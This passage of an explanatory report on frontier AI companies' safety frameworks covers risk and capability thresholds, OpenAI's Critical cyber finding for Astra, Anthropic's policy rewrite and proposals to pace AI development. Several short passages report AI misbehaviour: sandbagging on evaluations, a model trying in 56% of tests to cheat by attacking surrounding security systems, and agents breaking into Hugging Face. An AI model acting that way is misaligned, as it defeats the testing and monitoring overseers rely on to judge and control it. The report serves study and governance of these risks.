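| xAI | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure |
| OpenAI | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
| Meta | Outcomes described without figures, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud |
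| Google DeepMind | "Severe harm", with no definition |

OpenAI uses two of these definitions. Its Preparedness Framework calls the harm it covers "severe", while its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it has to comply with SB 53, uses California's definition of catastrophic risk. A cyberattack that did $20 billion of damage would be catastrophic under the second framework but too small to count as severe under the first. OpenAI says that it set the higher threshold to give the worst risks enough attention, and that its other safety work covers lesser harms.

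The choice of definition also affects how likely the harm must be to justify a halt. In the earlier example, where a halt costs $30 million and averts 60% of the harm, the company should halt if there is a 5% chance of $1 billion in damage or a 0.025% chance (1 in 4,000) of $200 billion in damage. A stop rule could start at the Californian level and require a lower probability as the harm grows. A rule that started at OpenAI's level would not cover an attack that killed 500 people.

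### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold specifies a harm and its probability. For example, a company might decide that its model must not add more than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a cyberattack that causes $1 billion in damage. A capability threshold serves as a stand-in for risk by specifying what a model can do, such as breaking into a well-defended network without help.

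Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) conclude in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that risk thresholds are better in principle than capability thresholds, because a capability can be harmless if nobody wants to misuse it or if society is well defended against it. Risk thresholds also let a company treat different dangers consistently. Without them, it might unknowingly accept ten times as much risk from cyberattacks as from biological weapons. Setting the limit in advance, as in drug trials, also makes it harder to change the limit to suit the results.

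Other industries already use such limits. British nuclear regulators consider the risk from a plant unacceptable if a member of the public's yearly chance of being killed is above 1 in 10,000, and broadly acceptable if it is below 1 in a million. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. But an AI company could not simply copy a figure, because the limits vary by industry and country. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the yearly probability that regulators accept ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion.

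The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate the probabilities well. There are few past incidents to learn from, so estimates depend on models and expert judgement, which are particularly unreliable for rare disasters. The relevant knowledge is also split between the developer, which knows what its model can do, and governments, which know more about who might misuse it. A strict limit gives the developer a reason to produce a low estimate, which it could easily do with so much uncertainty.

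Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. The company first chooses a limit on risk. It then works out how a model could lead to the harm, and finds the capability level at which the risk would exceed that limit without added safeguards.

Suppose the limit is the 0.1 percentage points above. Suppose also that ten criminal groups attempt such an attack each year, 20% of them get past the company's safeguards, and the model raises a group's chance of success by 1 percentage point. The model would then add about 2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a successful attack (10 × 20% × 1%), which is 20 times the limit. With the existing safeguards, the company could accept only a model that raised a group's chance of success by less than 0.05 points, so that level of help becomes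 the capability threshold. To accept a model that raised it by 1 point, the company would need safeguards that let through 1% of the groups instead of 20%.

The same example shows why comparing an estimate directly with the limit is risky. If each of the three inputs could be three times too high or too low, the model might add as little as 0.07 percentage points, which is within the limit, or as much as about 42, which would be intolerable.

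Using the estimate to set a capability threshold leaves this error in place but moves the argument earlier, when outsiders have time to challenge the inputs and the company does not yet know which of its models the threshold will stop. This makes the recommendation persuasive, provided the company publishes its reasoning. Koessler and colleagues also argue that regulators have the most legitimacy to set the limit on risk, because the public bears much of the harm.

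### OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability thresholds for cybersecurity, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working exploits for them without human help. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw, and a hardened system is one with strong defences. The exploits must include all levels of severity.
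- Given only a general goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking a hardened target and carry out the whole attack.

A model that writes exploits but cannot run an attack can therefore still be Critical. OpenAI is concerned that such a model could let one person break into military or industrial systems, or into OpenAI's own. The threshold is based on capability. OpenAI doesn't specify how many systems count as "many", and it hasn't published a risk threshold stating how likely severe harm has to be at this level.

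OpenAI starts with automated tests and decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may have crossed a threshold. Experts can then investigate further. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leaders. The leaders decide, so a high score does not trigger the safeguards automatically.

In September 2026, Astra became the first model that OpenAI judged to be Critical. As evidence, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that some of the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than OpenAI's previous model, and it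 also found and exploited two unreported flaws.

Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found new flaws in both, took over a computer when the browser opened a file, and gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user's account. This is strong evidence that Astra can write exploits, but two products are not "many" critical systems, so OpenAI had to judge how far the result would extend to others. OpenAI was right to be cautious, because testing dozens of critical systems would have taken longer while the danger remained.

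At the High level, OpenAI requires tighter security, safeguards against misuse before public release, and safeguards against the model's own unauthorised actions before large-scale internal use. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. The rule is to "halt further development" until OpenAI has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The more sensible reading is that the safeguards must be working before development resumes, because OpenAI also requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development. Read literally, though, the rule could allow development to resume once the standard was written down.

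That standard did not exist when OpenAI needed it. In 2025 the company expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It was still rewriting the framework on 18 August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By then it had known for 11 days that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the requirements staff drew up in the meantime, including stronger isolation from the internet and monitoring whenever Astra used tools. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers.

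Even a complete list of safeguards would not specify how well they have to work. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from 2025, criticises the company for not stating the level of assurance it requires, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This criticism is fair. If the safeguards must stop 99.9% of attacks, an outsider can check whether they do, but the wording "sufficiently minimize" lets OpenAI decide whether they work well enough.

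### When a level cannot be ruled out

OpenAI began to act before it had decided that Astra was Critical. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that level, and that it was tightening security and pausing any work on Astra that did not meet the tighter standard. Twenty-five days later, the company firmly concluded that Astra was Critical. Waiting for that conclusion would have left a Critical model under weaker controls for most of August.

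Acting when a level "cannot be ruled out" is much more cautious than acting when a model has probably reached it. Suppose a company's threshold is the ability to break into 30% of hardened systems, and its model breaks into three of 20 test systems. The best estimate of the model's success rate is 15%, half the threshold. But a model that could break into 30% of such systems would break into three or fewer out of 20 about 11% of the time, so a company that wanted to be 95% sure could not rule the level out.

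This rule gives a developer a good reason to improve its tests, because the less it knows, the sooner it has to act. But the rule needs a stated level of confidence, since nobody can rule anything out with certainty, and OpenAI has not published one.

Anthropic responded differently to the same kind of doubt in February 2026, when it decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It conceded that it was becoming hard to be confident of this. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing harmful goals of its own. According to its policy's web page, Anthropic published a report on sabotage risk anyway (Anthropic, 2026). The report gave outsiders much of the analysis that crossing the threshold would have required, but Anthropic still made the uncertain judgement in its own favour.

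*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September 2026, goes further. It argues that developers of the most advanced models should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the risk is acceptable. Developers would then have to justify every such run, even if no test suggested danger. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and admits that it will be hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

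### Thresholds at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

The companies set different thresholds even for the same danger, such as AI speeding up AI research so much that new risks appear faster than people can deal with them. Anthropic sets its threshold at twice the 2018–2024 rate of progress, so that two years of progress would take one. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that this means overall progress in AI capabilities, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough to meet the threshold.

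OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement requires either a superhuman AI researcher or several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace. A model that tripled the pace would probably cross Anthropic's threshold but would not meet OpenAI's fivefold test. OpenAI acknowledges that this test is a lagging indicator. After three months at that pace, the company would already have made 15 months' worth of progress. This lag makes the superhuman researcher condition more important, but "superhuman" is harder to measure.

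Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the 2025 version that Stelling and colleagues assessed, these levels covered cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Most of these dangers had a single level, whereas OpenAI has two, High and Critical. With a single level, a company gets no formal warning as a model approaches it. Google DeepMind was more specific about security, which it tied to a published scale from the research organisation RAND. It also had levels for models that might evade human control, but it described these as exploratory and did not say how much of that risk it would accept.

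Anthropic has changed its thresholds often. It published four versions of its policy between February and May 2026, and the last revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. It also publishes a comparison of the old and new text for each minor revision. Frequent changes can be good, since a threshold based on a poor understanding of the danger should be changed. But a company can also move a threshold because a model is about to cross it. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version of August 2025 left out. By then, xAI's Grok 4 had exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability.

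### How firmly companies commit to stopping

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores for each criterion run from 0%, if the framework doesn't mention it, to 100%, and a framework scores higher for a firm promise than for a phrase such as "may consider". One researcher scored each criterion, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

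Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The low scores partly reflect a deliberately demanding standard, but companies could do much better by copying one another. A company that adopted the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 54%.

One criterion is whether a company has a clear policy to put development on hold when it cannot achieve the safeguards it needs. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI scored 50%, and the other eight companies scored 25% or less. OpenAI promised to halt development at its Critical threshold but did not address withdrawing a model already in use. Meta promised to stop if its safeguards failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so the promise might not apply if a rival's model could do the same damage.

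Amazon's framework is detailed but weak on stopping development. Amazon scored 74% for its measures to prevent model theft, the highest of the 12 companies, because the framework spends nearly three pages on them and names specific encryption standards. Yet Amazon was among the eight companies that scored 25% or less for putting development on hold. Encryption helps prevent the theft of a dangerous model, but it doesn't determine what Amazon will do if its safeguards prove inadequate.

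The scores are a rough guide. xAI promised only that it "may" temporarily shut down a system, yet it scored the same 50% as OpenAI, whose wording is much firmer. The researchers assessed what companies had written, so a company that keeps a modest promise can score lower than one that breaks an ambitious promise. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third. Anthropic has rewritten its policy since the assessment, including its pledges about pausing.

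The study also suggests that companies have not followed the advice of Koessler and colleagues. None of the 12 expressed the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. None set a measurable standard, such as a maximum success rate for attacks, for its safeguards against misuse.

### Why the tests can mislead

A capability threshold depends on the tests used to measure it. These tests often become saturated, meaning that models score too highly for the test to distinguish between them. Astra's score of 100% on ExploitBench shows that it can do everything the test requires, but not how much more it can do. A saturated test can no longer show that a model is safe, though it can still show that a model is dangerous if its tasks are hard enough.

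Weak elicitation has the opposite effect, making a model look less capable than it is. Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model, for example by giving it better tools or more attempts. A model that solves a task on 10% of attempts will solve it at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time. An attacker can usually try ten times, so a test that allows one attempt would badly underestimate the danger. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, though it thought the effect on its conclusions was probably small. OpenAI treats any single set of results as a lower bound on capability, because people keep finding ways to get more out of the same model.

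A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If it deliberately does worse, they call this sandbagging. OpenAI's remedy is to find a testing method that overcomes sandbagging, or else to assume a cautious upper limit on what the model can do. Assuming the limit is safer if nobody is sure that the testing method has worked.

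Evaluation awareness can also distort tests of whether a model will break rules. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat this way in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging if it took the situation to be real, but if it recognised the test, it might behave differently outside one.

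### The survey of 16 staff

When tests saturate, companies have to rely more on judgement. Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 concluded that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. METR, an organisation that tests the capabilities of AI models, found in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work were saturated and that the conclusion was based mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

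The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely", meaning a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero, so even a unanimous "Unlikely" could not have shown that the chance was very low.

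Five of the 16 initially gave a different answer, and Anthropic contacted them to discuss their answers. Anthropic then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but following up only the worrying answers could still bias the result. Employees could also see from the survey's title and introduction that it would help decide whether the model had reached the next safety level, which may have encouraged reassuring answers.

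METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument. Anthropic treated the risk as low because the model could not fully automate research, but progress could still speed up dangerously if AI did all the engineering and experiments while people chose only the overall direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the fact that, after months of public use, there were no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. In an earlier review of the same model's sabotage risk, METR (2026) also based some of its confidence on weeks of public use without a major incident. Evidence from public use helps in deciding whether to keep a model in service, but it is not available when deciding whether to release one, which is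 when a threshold for catastrophic risk matters most.

METR recommended surveying more people, wording the questions neutrally and adding an answer option such as "less than 1%". It also suggested tracking earlier signs of acceleration, such as how quickly AI algorithms become more efficient. These changes would be easy to make. Without an outside reviewer who could see the questions, the survey's flaws might have gone unnoticed. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review but did not, and it removed nothing from the text.

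Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, to request such reviews. The next Risk Report was published in August, and the trust had not requested a review for it when Zvi Mowshowitz discussed the report in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

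## Company promises to stop, and the pressure of competition

A capability threshold constrains a company only if the company has said what it will do when a model crosses it. The leading developers first promised to stop. They later added exceptions that depend on what rivals do, and in 2026 Anthropic dropped its general promise.

### The 2023 pledge and the Seoul commitments

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with higher levels for more capable models. Mowshowitz quotes the policy's central sentence in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. In that sentence, Anthropic said that following this scheme "implies that we commit to pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their deployment, whenever it could build a model but could not provide the safeguards required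 at that model's level.

The policy's exception for rivals was narrow at first. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. From October 2024, Anthropic could loosen them if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

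The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that the company loosened other parts of the policy too. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each new safety level before its models reached the level below. On 14 May 2025 it stopped requiring its ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders, and it activated ASL-3 safeguards the same month. It argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, not from a few employees stealing a model. That may be right, but relaxing a requirement in the month it takes effect gives outsiders reason to doubt that it would ever have made the company stop.

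In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. Each agreed to set its own thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below them. No other joint promise by the industry comes as close to NIST's stop-use principle. The commitments make no exception for a company whose rivals are less careful, but they are voluntary. None of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed had stated an acceptable probability of harm, so it would be hard to show that any of them had broken the promise.

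### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

OpenAI added its own exception in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, dated April 2025. That version seems to be current. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and it does not appear to have published the rewrite it was working on in August.

The exception applies when another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then lower its own requirements for that kind of capability, but only if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

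These conditions are stricter than Anthropic's were. A rival that is about to cross a threshold does not trigger the exception, and OpenAI cannot invoke it in secret. However, the exception could shorten a halt at the Critical level, because OpenAI could resume development sooner if it lowered its standard for safeguards.

The condition about overall risk is also weaker than it looks, because each company can meet it separately. Suppose a careless developer's model creates a 2% yearly chance of a catastrophic cyberattack. Five other companies then relax their safeguards, and each adds 0.2 percentage points. Each can fairly call its own contribution small, but together they raise the risk by half, from 2% to 3%. A better condition would limit the total increase from all companies that use such an exception, though no company could enforce that alone.

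### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026 and has revised it four times since. Its policy page, last updated on 2 December, still lists version 3.4, from July, as the latest. The table compares the old policy with version 3.4.

| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Pause training or deployment if safeguards fall short, with an exception for careless rivals | Delay in two competitive situations; otherwise free to pause but not bound to |
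| Existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 | ASL-3 or stronger, whatever rivals do |
| Security against theft by states | Required at higher capability levels | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Automated AI research | A written case that risks are acceptable, once a model can do an entry-level researcher's job | A "strong argument" for safety, recommended for the whole industry at a much higher threshold |
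| Public goals for safety work | None required | A Frontier Safety Roadmap, which is not binding |
| Overall risk assessment | None required | A Risk Report every three to six months |

Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic's policy change affects future safeguards. Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. Under the old policy, it started from a high standard and could lower it if rivals were careless. Now it starts from a lower standard and promises to raise it only if rivals do the same or Anthropic has a clear lead.

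Anthropic still promises to delay in two narrow situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Neither promise applies when rivals are close behind and some are careless, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

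Both promises also depend on the definition of "highly capable". A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the automation of research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. A model that could help design a new pandemic virus would not qualify on that ground alone. In July Anthropic clarified that the second test isn't met if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. This makes sense for detecting runaway progress, but less sense as a trigger for a delay, because a company could come to depend on AI for most of its research without meeting the test.

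The other revisions made smaller changes. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause in any circumstances. Later that month, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve outside reviewers. The July version also let Anthropic share unredacted Risk Reports with as few as 200 employees, instead of all staff with ordinary clearance.

### What Risk Reports and external review add

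In a Risk Report, Anthropic must assess the risk that remains after its safeguards, discuss whether its models have crossed its thresholds, and explain why the benefits justify the risk. The reports cover its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research. If Anthropic decides to continue despite high risk across the industry, partly because rivals are also dangerous, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe its efforts to bring about regulation. If that comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must approve the report.

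This is an improvement, because a company that crosses its own threshold and continues anyway will have to defend the decision in public. But the report can come after the decision. When Anthropic finds that an internal model is significantly riskier than any it has analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis and does not have to stop using the model in the meantime.

Anthropic must commission an external review when a report covers a highly capable model and omits information that outsiders would need to judge the risk, or when the trust asks for one. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see an almost unredacted report, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They can criticise the company's reasoning, as METR did with the survey of 16 staff, but they cannot halt anything. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling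 Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, normally make the final decision.

### The dispute over version 3

Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but a lengthy laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. Governments had acted slowly, and the higher levels required some safeguards that no company could put in place alone. RAND describes the strictest level on its security scale, designed to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

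The main reason was competition. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen".

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it more fully in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He concedes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", but he never saw pausing alone as a main purpose of such policies, which were meant to push companies to build safeguards and to prepare the ground for regulation. The old policy worked well in pushing the company to build safeguards when a goal was difficult but achievable, as with ASL-3 protection against users trying to extract help with weapons. When a goal was out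 of reach, staff had a reason to argue that a model was below the threshold, which distorted the company's judgement of risk.

Some evidence supports Karnofsky's view that achievable goals work. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal system that could match all the participants in its public bounty programme combined at finding ways around its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal in October, almost three months early. However, Anthropic graded its own work, and meeting an achievable goal does not show what the company will do when it needs a safeguard it cannot achieve.

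Mowshowitz agrees that dropping the promise openly was better than quietly breaking it later, but still considers the change a breach of a promise people had relied on. Anthropic employees had defended the policy to critics as a clear commitment to pause, and the company benefited from that impression when recruiting. Mowshowitz also argues that the old promise worked because breaking it would make people angry. In this view, a company that responds to that anger by making fewer promises removes the only means of enforcement, and Anthropic now has only statements of intent.

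Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later viewed it more favourably. They compare three options: keep the promise and actually pause, keep it and use the exception, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the last, partly because relying on the exception would tempt Anthropic to understate how much risk its own models add. But version 3 creates the same temptation, since Anthropic can still justify continuing by arguing that its models add little to the danger from others. Anthropic could instead have kept a pause as the default and copied OpenAI's stricter conditions for departing from it. It would then have needed evidence about a particular rival before continuing. Now it needs that evidence only if it chooses to rely on a comparison with rivals.

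### Does a lone halt only change who leads?

The competition argument is most convincing when the risk is misuse and competing models are similar. Suppose three companies offer equally capable models, and their safeguards let through 10%, 20% and 60% of criminals' attempts to get help with an attack. If criminals use whichever model is easiest to exploit, a halt by the most careful company leaves their success rate at 60%, while a halt by the least careful one cuts it to 20%. The argument is therefore much weaker coming from the least careful developer than from the most careful. But any developer can claim to be the most careful, and outsiders often cannot check whether the claim is true.

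The argument from competition is much weaker when the harm comes from a company's own system. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face because of how OpenAI ran its test, and carelessness by rivals would not have made the break-in less harmful. Suppose each of three companies has an independent 2% yearly chance of losing control of its agents and causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 5.9%, and it falls to about 4.0% if one company halts. The benefit would be smaller if that company's customers moved to its rivals, who then ran more agents, but it would disappear only if the rivals' combined risk rose by as much as the halted company's fell.

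The argument also fails when the company that halts is ahead. If nobody else will have a comparable model for three months, criminals have no substitute during that time, and the company would still be ahead after a six-week halt. A leader's progress can also help its followers. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because the Chinese companies would have less capable models to learn from or steal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that being ahead gives a company more influence over others' safety practices, but concedes that it "also accelerates the field".

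Anthropic's influence on its rivals is another problem for the argument. Anthropic credits its 2023 policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months, and Amodei calls this kind of influence a "Race to the Top". If rivals copy Anthropic's safeguards, they might also copy a halt. They might also copy its decision to drop a promise to halt, which is what worries Williams and Freund. Anthropic can fairly reply that companies copy cheap practices more readily than expensive ones, and a long halt would be very expensive. Karnofsky adds that a lone pause might make the company look alarmist and help its rivals raise money.

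There is little evidence on how much a company loses by halting alone. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay its next model by at least six weeks, and its shares rose by about 8% in early trading, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters. Investors evidently did not expect a short delay to ruin the company. However, other news in the announcement may have contributed to the rise, and investors might react differently to a year-long halt.

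### Dropping the threshold or seeking agreement

Even where the competition argument holds, it concerns what one company should do about a risk, not whether the risk is acceptable. A 2% yearly chance of catastrophe doesn't become tolerable because a rival imposes the same chance. Anthropic accepts this to some extent, since it still publishes thresholds and the safeguards it thinks the whole industry needs, but it no longer promises to act on them unilaterally.

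The best replacement for that promise depends on what the rivals want. If each company would halt as long as it could be sure the others would, conditional promises and a way to verify them may be enough. If every company prefers a joint halt to a race but gains by racing whatever the others do, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement also needs penalties. Karnofsky thinks the present situation is worse, because some companies close to the lead would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, no voluntary agreement will hold those companies, and the argument for dropping the promise is also an argument for regulation. Williams and Freund say Anthropic's own logic should have led it to campaign harder for stronger rules.

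The competition argument therefore justifies seeking an agreement, and perhaps a narrow exception for misuse that a rival's model already makes possible, but not removing the general promise to halt. That promise should be unconditional for dangers from a company's own system, such as agents that escape its control, because halting reduces the risk whatever rivals do.

### The turn to coordination in 2026

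The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* recounts that on 4 June 2026 Anthropic published "When AI builds itself", a report on AI systems that help to build their successors. Anthropic argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the development of the most advanced AI. It proposed a global mechanism loosely modelled on treaties limiting intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The leading developers would all have to take part and have a credible way to show that they had slowed down. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* notes that the company gave few details, and quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubted that the call was genuine. A blog post, *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), points out that a pause would also suit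 Anthropic, whose billions in revenue would keep coming in.

In late July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed the Pacing the Frontier letter. In the letter, which Lifland and colleagues quote, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the means to slow down together and did not ask for an immediate halt.

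In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities. Its proposals included outside evaluators working inside companies, joint control of the pace by industry and democratic governments, and coordination with China. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially under a plan from the head of the company that was then winning the race. This objection is fair for any limit that leading companies set among themselves, since the limit could also protect them from newer competitors.

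In the second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" but proposed five elements for a law, including limits on how quickly companies may use new models to build the next ones. Parekh reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model in this way, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's voluntary delay is about a sixth to a quarter of the one Amodei wants for everyone, which gives a rough idea of how much competition weakens a promise made alone. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. That promise applies regardless of what rivals do, but it sets no threshold for when Anthropic would have to stop. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn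 out well if everyone does their job.

OpenAI made its own proposal the same day. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Developers would therefore halt at each limit by default, as under the Seoul commitments, but all the companies would use the same measure.

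The suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

A model that always gives the correct word a probability of 1 in 8 has a perplexity of 8. If it improves to 1 in 4, its perplexity falls to 4. The measure takes little compute and doesn't saturate as quickly as a test with a maximum score.

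Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text. These are serious objections to using perplexity alone, but developers could combine it with tests of dangerous abilities and halt when a model reached the limit on either.

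Any such agreement also faces a legal problem, because competitors who jointly delay their products may be acting as a cartel. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not have to wait for one.

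The subscribers have to show that there was an agreement, because American law generally allows companies to reach the same decision independently. If they succeed, a good motive may not be a sufficient defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding to protect public safety. The risk of a similar ruling could discourage companies from promising to halt if their competitors do, which is the kind of promise the competition argument supports.

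A waiver would reduce that risk, but it could also give the companies cover to discuss prices or keep out competitors. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's questions for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could allow companies to share test results and ways of verifying a halt while forbidding talk of prices or customers. If a law required the halt, the companies would not need an agreement among themselves.

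## Regulators' powers to order a stop

A legal order to halt binds a company whatever its rivals do. EU law allows regulators to issue such orders against AI systems, though many of the underlying rules do not apply yet. In the United States, new AI laws mostly require companies to disclose dangers, so regulators who want to stop a system have to rely on older laws, such as those on vehicles or consumer protection.

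### What applies in the EU now

The EU AI Act applies in stages. Shortly before its main rules were due to begin, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort emergency patients or screen job applicants, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. Lawmakers said they delayed the rules because the technical standards companies needed were not ready.

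The table shows the main provisions on stopping. The Act calls a developer a "provider".

| Provision | Who acts | Finding required | Time limit | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
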